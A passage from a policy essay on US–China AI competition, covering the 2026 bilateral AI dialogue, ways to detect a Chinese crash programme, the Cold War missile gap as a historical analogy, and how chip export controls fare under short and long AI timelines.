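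The United States and China also gave different accounts of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. It didn't appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his version and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

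| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What the leaders said in Shenzhen | They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act alone in major military actions | Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

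The two governments also differ in their wider aims. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

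Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they also haven't said publicly how anyone would monitor the military understanding.

The talks have so far continued despite a new dispute over chips. In November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced semiconductors, and China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese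 newspaper United Daily News, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

Talks of this kind are only weak evidence that neither side is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. A channel for reporting accidents makes accidental war less likely during a race, but it doesn't slow either side down.

### What would settle the question

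Information about China's intentions is scarce because, as JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out, neither governments nor companies have much reason to reveal their progress or limits. DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that the gap between the United States and China was far narrower than outsiders had thought, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have also often overestimated Chinese progress.

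The same paper proposes that intelligence analysts measure how much electricity Chinese data centres use, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers. A crash programme would probably need a lot of electricity in a few places. Leading researchers might also stop publishing and move to the same laboratory. One of these changes could have an innocent explanation, such as a large commercial data centre, but several together would be hard to explain without a state project.

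The absence of such signs is more reassuring when analysts are better at detecting them, so better monitoring is useful even when it finds nothing. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret crash programme. Analysts would notice signs of a real programme 70 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. If they see nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 8 percent. If they would notice a real programme only 30 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent.

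An official order to pool the leading companies' chips, or to exempt frontier models from review before release, would be much stronger evidence of a race than a speech about national strength.

The talks could also provide evidence of whether China is racing. Abiri proposed in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that they next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Either government could agree to exchange views on this while still racing. A binding commitment to test models before release would be better evidence, because it could delay a country's own companies. A government determined to be first would probably refuse it or insist on terms that nobody could check.

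## The Cold War missile gap as a precedent

American officials have misjudged a rival's programme before. Between 1957 and 1961 many of them believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads, much faster than the United States, and they called this supposed advantage the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, far fewer than the United States. Some critics of the AI race with China cite the episode as a warning.

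### From Sputnik to the satellite photographs

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November the Security Resources Panel, led by H. Rowan Gaither, presented its secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), to President Eisenhower's National Security Council. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the work began as one of several studies connected with a federal shelter programme, and more than 90 people took part. The panel warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases.

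Five days later the intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for the president. They thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of documents and histories, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. In July 1955 American air attachés saw 28 long-range Bison bombers fly over Moscow, and the Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many. Analysts projected about 500 within four or five years, based on the size of the factory and the number of bombers needed to attack American targets. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The numbers ran in groups of five,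 not the batches of ten the Air Force had assumed, so the factory was making about half as many bombers as the Air Force had thought. The bomber projections collapsed around the time of Sputnik. By Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, claimed that there had been many more. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat and former Air Force secretary, took him to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier reasoned that a missile needs at least 20 tests before it is ready, so if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles, it must have run more than six. His reasoning was sound, but the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong. A committee led by an Air Force colonel found no evidence of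 more tests.

The following year, a panel of outside experts expected to find 30 to 40 tests but found 25, and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The CIA accepted this conclusion, but the Air Force still believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would build as many missiles as they needed to achieve it.

John F. Kennedy began speaking of a missile gap in 1958 and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign to argue that the Eisenhower administration was weak on defence. He and other Democrats relied largely on the Air Force's figures. Officials briefed Kennedy on the actual situation during the campaign, and historians still question how much he knew when he repeated the claim. In the spring of 1963 he asked his national security adviser for a study of what had happened.

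Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics, but not enough to settle whether a missile gap existed. U-2 spy planes had photographed the main Soviet test centres but only part of the rest of the country, and he stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because Moscow complained about them. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph two suspected ICBM sites. That August the first fully successful CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax.

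In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, since published by the State Department, described this estimate as "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies cut it to 10 to 25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported the main finding in the Washington Post.

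### The projected and actual numbers

The table below counts launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one. The February 1960 projections come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The August 1960 projections for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those for mid-1963 also appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The actual numbers come from a formerly secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint.

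| Who made the estimate, and when | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | State Department |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 | State Department |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | Not given | 400 | CIA |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | Not given | 700 | CIA |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | Not given | 200 | CIA |
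| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | Bird and Bird |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | Not given | 75–125 | State Department |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 | State Department |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 | Bird and Bird |

The joint estimate of February 1960 overstated the size of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 by a factor of 35 to 50. In August 1960, even the lowest estimate, from the Army and Navy, was more than 12 times too high. Once analysts had satellite photographs, they accurately forecast the force's size in mid-1963.

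### Why the estimates were so wrong

American analysts knew much more about what the Soviet Union could build than about what it was building. *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) concluded that it had the scientists and the industry to develop and mass-produce the missiles it needed. That was largely right, but the first Soviet ICBM needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw tests of the first missile continue and expected a large deployment.

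In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that analysts now judged what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. But they had little direct evidence of its intentions either, so they inferred them partly from what its military would need. The analysts behind the February estimate calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be confident of crippling American bomber bases. They doubted that its leaders would pay for a crash programme, so they estimated that it would have 140 to 200.

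In August 1960 the agencies admitted they couldn't identify any operational launch sites outside the test range, or any troops training to use ICBMs. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were ignoring this negative evidence. He had a good case, because the CIA's missile specialists thought a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, as well as many factories. The Soviet Union might have hidden a few launchers, but it would have struggled to hide a programme of that size.

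The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate, because a larger Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles. Kaplan describes officers in its bomber command who claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from a low estimate, and other officials discounted their figures partly for that reason. Officials also distrusted the Navy because its intelligence chief had refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. An agency's motive was a good reason to check its figures, but anyone who rejected the Army and Navy's estimates for that reason would have rejected the most accurate ones.

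Historians disagree about how much these interests explain. Kaplan thinks they drove the whole episode. Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts, accept that self-interest biased the services but put more weight on Soviet secrecy, and they call the estimates of Soviet strength "reasonable, although erroneous". The lack of evidence probably explains why every agency's figures were too high, and self-interest probably explains why the Air Force's were the highest and the last to fall.

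The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the confusion by boasting in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Such boasts may have made the Soviet Union look stronger in its disputes with the West, but they also gave the Air Force and its allies in Congress an argument for more American missiles.

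Eisenhower couldn't answer his critics fully without revealing the U-2. He told Symington only that the senator's sources could not know everything senior officials knew. Even experts with security clearances could be misled. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and relied mainly on the Air Force's own. Its analysts tested their conclusions against attacks with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They thought they were being cautious, but they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

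The Gaither report was harder to keep secret, and most of its recommendations soon appeared in the Washington Post. National Security Council records show that the vice president then saw no particular problem with publishing the recommendations but thought publishing the timetable would be dangerous. The full report stayed secret until January 1973, when a review committee agreed to a request from The New York Times.

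### What followed

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, along with Polaris missiles on submarines.

Some of this would have been sensible without a missile gap. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in 1959 that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a first strike and could be used in reply, not how many missiles each side had. Submarines were very hard to destroy whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 400. *War Room*, the online journal of the US Army War College, similarly describes the Gaither panel's work as worst-case planning with both strengths and weaknesses.

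To protect its bombers, the Air Force spread them over more bases and kept some in the air, which also strengthened its case for more planes. But it resisted putting them in underground shelters, officially because shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not work. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for more planes.

The Soviets didn't try to match the American numbers at first. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inferiority but would try to offset it by other means. Khrushchev had already put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether he mainly wanted to protect Cuba or to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

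Soviet ICBM construction did accelerate. By October 1963, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working launchers and about 220 under construction. It had begun all 18 launch complexes before December 1961, so the Kennedy administration's later orders can't have prompted them, though earlier American programmes might have. By the early 1970s it had more ICBMs than the United States. American analysts had been right that Soviet leaders wanted a large force, but had expected it about a decade too early. For a debate about AI timelines, the most useful lesson may be that a government can be right about what a rival wants and still make bad decisions because it is wrong about when the rival will get it.

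### How writers on AI use the episode

Belfield and Ruhl (2022) make the most direct comparison with AI in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They discuss the missile gap alongside the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl argue that in both cases Americans raced against a rival who wasn't racing and hastened the development of a dangerous weapon. They see the same risk in warnings of an "AI gap" with China.

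Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union "exactly four ICBMs" against about 40 American ones. Intelligence agencies had in fact estimated 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs, though the later count was four. Belfield and Ruhl's argument that better intelligence could have delayed ICBMs is plausible, but the delay might have been short because the Soviet Union was already developing two improved missiles.

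They think American scientists were right to start work on the bomb in 1942, given how little the scientists knew about Germany, but they complain that nobody looked hard enough for better evidence. They also point out that Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, so the American sprint helped a later rival. The AI Futures Project uses the same logic when it warns that China could steal an American system.

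More recent writers use the Cold War more loosely. *Do We Have an AI Gap*, a trade-press column, asks whether fear of Chinese AI is a repeat of the missile gap and describes how the money had been spent by the time people questioned the threat. In January 2026 a Foreign Affairs essay by Colin Kahl, reprinted by QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), compared the administration's AI policy with the space race and the nuclear build-up. He argues that the United States and China are following different paths, so they are not in a contest with one finish line and one winner. That is a stronger objection than the missile gap provides, because the Soviet Union really was developing ICBMs and Americans were wrong mainly about how many and how soon.

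### How well the comparison fits AI

The missile gap is a poor reason to doubt that China is a serious competitor in AI. In the late 1950s no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and CIA scientists had to work out its size and weight from radar and radio signals. By contrast, anyone can test a released Chinese model, and on most estimates Chinese models follow American ones fairly closely.

The missile gap is a better reason to doubt claims about Chinese intentions. People who conclude that China must be racing to build powerful AI because it has skilled engineers, plentiful electricity and an obvious interest in the technology are reasoning much as American analysts did about Soviet missiles. A Chinese company that promises AGI may also be exaggerating, as Khrushchev did. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so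 push others to chase abilities that may be unachievable.

Secrecy still distorts the debate, though private companies now hold much of the evidence. Lawmakers who want to know how fast AI is speeding up its own development can't see most of what METR saw at Anthropic. Companies that cite China when they oppose rules also have something to gain, as the Air Force did. One test of how seriously they take the threat is whether they would accept costly protection that brings them no extra business, such as strict security against theft. A company that fears China but resists rules requiring such protection is in much the same position as the Air Force was over its bomber shelters.

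Satellite photographs may be less decisive for AI than they were for the missile gap. Soviet launch sites resembled the test range, so photo interpreters learned what to look for, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a frontier model.

### A feared programme that was real

The estimate that ended the missile gap also confirmed another Soviet threat. In February 1960 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 250 launchers for medium-range missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 250 to 300, mostly in the western Soviet Union and aimed at NATO targets in Europe, according to the State Department. They also raised their forecast for the following two years to 350–450, because Soviet planners seemed to want more launchers than the agencies had supposed.

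The same agencies, studying the same secretive government in the same years, were therefore about right on one type of missile and badly wrong on another. A European government that had dismissed both warnings as Air Force propaganda would have ignored hundreds of real launchers. Skeptics were also wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb. As Graylin notes, the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and the Navy's intelligence chief still doubted the Soviet bomb for years after the test.

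The two mistakes are not equally bad. If ignoring a real Chinese race would be four times as bad as racing by mistake, and racing were the right response to a real race, the United States should race whenever it thought the chance of one was above 20 percent. In the earlier example, an official who started at 20 percent dropped to about 8 percent after good monitoring found no sign of a crash programme, which would be enough to decide against racing. If a joint race would be as dangerous as losing, however, the threshold would be much higher, and even a confirmed Chinese race might not justify an American one.

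The time needed to get such evidence matters more if timelines are short. Belief in the missile gap lasted almost four years, from the estimate of November 1957 to that of September 1961. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the United States might not discover a similar mistake until the race was over, whether it had raced needlessly or missed a real rival. Eisenhower approved CORONA in February 1958, and it took two and a half years and 14 attempts to produce useful photographs. A new monitoring system that started in December 2026 and took as long would be ready in mid-2029. Analysts can start sooner with existing sources, but on the shortest timelines they may have to rely on those sources alone.

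## Chip export controls under short and long timelines

A government that can't tell whether China is racing can still use export controls to limit the computing power China would race with. How much the controls help depends on when powerful AI arrives.

### What the United States controls, and why

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, and to more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). By autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in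 China, wherever it wanted to use them, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former White House official under President Biden, explained to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 why export controls target chips. AI developers need electricity, talented people and computing power. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase, and trains far more scientists and engineers. Chhabra (2025) concluded in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". He estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American companies' output was probably about a hundred times larger.

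Together those figures imply a 400-fold gap in computing power. The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia that Anthropic cited implies a 25-fold gap for 2026. Either gap would be hard to close quickly. The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China.

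Chips are also harder to steal or hide than training methods. Amodei thinks that a smuggler could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to move in secret.

### Which comes first

Export controls immediately reduce the number of chips Chinese companies can buy. Over several years, they also push those companies toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gain the money and experience to make better chips. The effect of the controls therefore depends on whether powerful AI arrives before or after China can make enough advanced chips for its own AI developers.

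Suppose China becomes self-sufficient in chips in 2035 if the United States keeps its controls, in line with Scott Alexander's estimate of ten years. Suppose also that if American companies sell freely, China becomes self-sufficient in 2040, because Chinese buyers have less need for domestic chips.

| Powerful AI arrives in | With controls | With sales | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | China is short of chips | China has plenty of American chips | They help the United States |
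| 2037 | China makes its own chips | China still relies on American chips | They backfire, because the United States has lost a means of pressure |
| 2045 | China makes its own chips | China makes its own chips | They no longer matter much |

On these dates, the case for controls holds for anyone who expects powerful AI before 2035, including the median Metaculus forecaster, who expects it in 2033.

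How often controls would backfire depends on how much they speed up China's chip industry. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said there was "next to no likelihood that we can stop the indigenization train", meaning China's drive to make its own chips. He described a pattern in Chinese industrial policy in which the country buys a technology until domestic companies can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. If he is right, China becomes self-sufficient at about the same time with or without controls, and the middle row of the table no longer applies.

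The Chinese government's conduct supports Chhabra. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that China had restricted sales of some of its H200 chips to Chinese customers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A government that wanted to stay on American hardware would have welcomed the chips. But earlier American restrictions may have led it to stop wanting that. Chhabra says that relying on American technology became a bad bet for Beijing after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Even if restrictions helped create China's determination to stop relying on American chips, lifting them now probably wouldn't remove it.

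Anyone who doesn't expect powerful AI until 2045 needs another reason to support broad controls. Military use is one, but Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Chhabra, guessed that at most about 2 percent of the chips go directly to uses such as nuclear weapons modelling. Chhabra replied that some harm to ordinary commerce was unavoidable and that governments should accept more of it if AI could be transformative. His answer therefore also relies partly on a short timeline.

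### The advocates' window

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* made the best-known version of this case in January 2025. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips by then. If China had them too, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China didn't have them, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI for a time, and they might keep their lead by using it to build even better AI.

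The argument also depends on when Chinese chips can compete with American ones. Amodei wrote in a footnote that they wouldn't "any time soon", and that judgement has held up better than his forecast for powerful AI, which has since slipped by about a year. The delay hardly weakens his argument, because China is still far from self-sufficient in chips.

Amodei wrote the essay just after DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to show that a company could match American models without many chips. He replied that when training becomes cheaper, developers use the saving to train smarter models. If a better method halves the cost of a given ability, a company with $100 million can get what used to cost $200 million, and a rival with ten times as many chips benefits from the same improvement. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 chips worth around $1 billion, which was enough for R1 but far short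 of the millions he thought powerful AI would need.

Chhabra calls the period before China can make its own chips a "window". He told the subcommittee that companies would build powerful AI "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In the interview he was less certain, putting the chance of transformative abilities within three years at perhaps 60 or 70 percent. He also thought hardware would remain an American advantage "for the next several years". If powerful AI arrives two or three years later than he forecast, the window will probably still be open.

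At the growth rate used earlier for the overhang, 5.7-fold a year, the chips would give China about five months of progress if they doubled its effective computing power. That probably overstates the gain, since Chinese models are already closer to American ones than one would expect from their chips.

### The delay between chips and models

New controls can also come too late. After a company buys chips, it has to install them, experiment with them, train a model and then refine it. DeepSeek's stock reportedly included H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until BIS banned them in October 2023. Amodei thinks these chips probably arrived before the ban. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, in late 2024, more than a year after the ban.

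The delay differs for each kind of control. The estimates below are rough and assume that a new control starts in January 2027.

| What the control restricts | What China loses | When its models are affected | Most useful if powerful AI arrives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power abroad | Access to chips that are already running | Within months | 2027 or later |
| Chip sales | New data centres | After a year or more | 2028 to the early 2030s |
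| Chipmaking tools | New factories and the chips they would make | After several years | The 2030s |

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a ban on chip sales starting that January would have little effect on who trains it, and new sales that year would do little to help China train one first. Earlier controls would matter more, because they would already have determined how many chips each country has.

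New chips would still be useful for running a model after it was trained. Each copy of an automated researcher needs computing power, so a country with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies. Controls on chip sales could therefore affect what China did with powerful AI in 2028, even if they came too late to affect how that AI was trained.

Controls on chipmaking tools are better suited to somewhat longer timelines because they delay China's self-sufficiency. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2037 could reasonably support selling chips to China, to reduce demand for Huawei's, but oppose selling it the machines to make its own. But tool controls, like chip controls, give China a reason to develop substitutes. Chhabra wants to extend the tool controls to components and to the servicing of machines that China already has.

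### The case for selling

Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, argues that controls help China in the long run. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wants American companies to get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers, but he warned that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry.

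The strongest argument against controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that without Nvidia, Huawei has a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set standards that other countries may adopt. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for research that keeps American chipmakers ahead. Nvidia has a large financial interest in the argument, since Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion, but the reasoning would be sound in a competition that lasted for decades.

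The argument for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers is much weaker on a short timeline. Suppose American companies sell freely until 2029, when powerful AI looks imminent and Washington stops the sales. China would keep every chip it had bought and could go on training models with them for years. Dependence gives the United States power over future supplies, which matter less the closer powerful AI is.

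Dependence on Nvidia may not last long in any case. Its software has made it inconvenient for developers to switch to other chips, but Schneider pointed out that Anthropic already trains on Amazon's chips and Google on its own. They switched for commercial reasons, and Chhabra thinks a determined state could probably do it too.

Other critics object that controls help cause the race they are meant to help the United States win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) calls the arms race with China a self-fulfilling prophecy and argues that controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on critical minerals and blocked cooperation on AI safety. It also quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

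The claim about cooperation now looks too strong, because talks between Washington and Beijing have so far continued despite the new American controls of November 2026. The warning about Taiwan is harder to answer. Factories there make most of the advanced American-designed chips, and the Cairo Review warns that China might act against the island if it believed American companies were using those chips to get close to AGI. A short timeline would make Beijing's concern more urgent and the controls more valuable to Washington. On a long timeline, China could build its own chip industry and would have less reason to take such a risk.

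### The record in 2025 and 2026

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In December, days after Chhabra warned senators against selling chips as powerful as the H200, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy that chip. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times, and sales depended partly on American buyers having enough chips.

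Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released in November 2026. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. It was almost 18 times DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025 and was approaching the millions that Amodei feared, though the government had approved about two dozen companies as buyers or server assemblers.

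None of those chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chips that arrived in the second half of 2026 would be unlikely to produce a new model before 2027. The decision therefore offers no evidence yet that sales help Chinese developers catch up or keep China dependent on American hardware.

On 15 November the administration announced a rule closing a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant volumes" is 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so a data centre could rent about 750 of them to such customers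 before suppliers needed a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law that would let it control the practice.

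Congress may now write stricter controls into law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, became the last of the lawmakers whose approval the measures needed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

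- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies if necessary. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies would need American permission instead.

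As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text of the defence bill or voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures are likely to become law if they stay in this one. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

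If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban could end after its 18-month minimum, in mid-2028, around when many forecasters with short timelines expect powerful AI. Lau and colleagues described a November draft that would have made the ban permanent. A permanent ban fits a short timeline better, but it would be harder to justify if China became self-sufficient before powerful AI arrived. Congress could review the ban when Chinese chips reached a stated level of performance and output, instead of choosing a date.

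### Opponents of domestic rules disagree about chips

People who resist domestic rules because of China often disagree about selling chips to it. President Trump opposes state AI laws and has allowed H200 sales to China, though he wants to withhold Blackwells. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose chamber put the ten-year state-law moratorium into its 2025 budget bill, supports adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Scott also stressed national security at the Senate hearing, which his committee titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

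The administration is also divided. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department approved the H200 licences. BIS, part of that department, made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

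The dominance version of the race argument supports chip controls much more clearly than it supports blocking domestic safety rules. Doubling China's computing power could move its developers ahead by about five months, while a disclosure duty might delay American developers by four days. Someone who expects a decisive race by 2030 and opposes the disclosure duty but supports large chip sales would have to believe that the sales barely increase China's computing power, or that Chinese companies can't use the extra chips in time.

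The economic version of the argument can support both selling chips abroad and opposing conflicting state laws. If the aim is to win markets over several decades, chip sales earn money and spread American technology, while conflicting state laws raise costs at home. But someone who makes that argument can't also claim that delaying a frontier model by a few days could decide which country leads this century.
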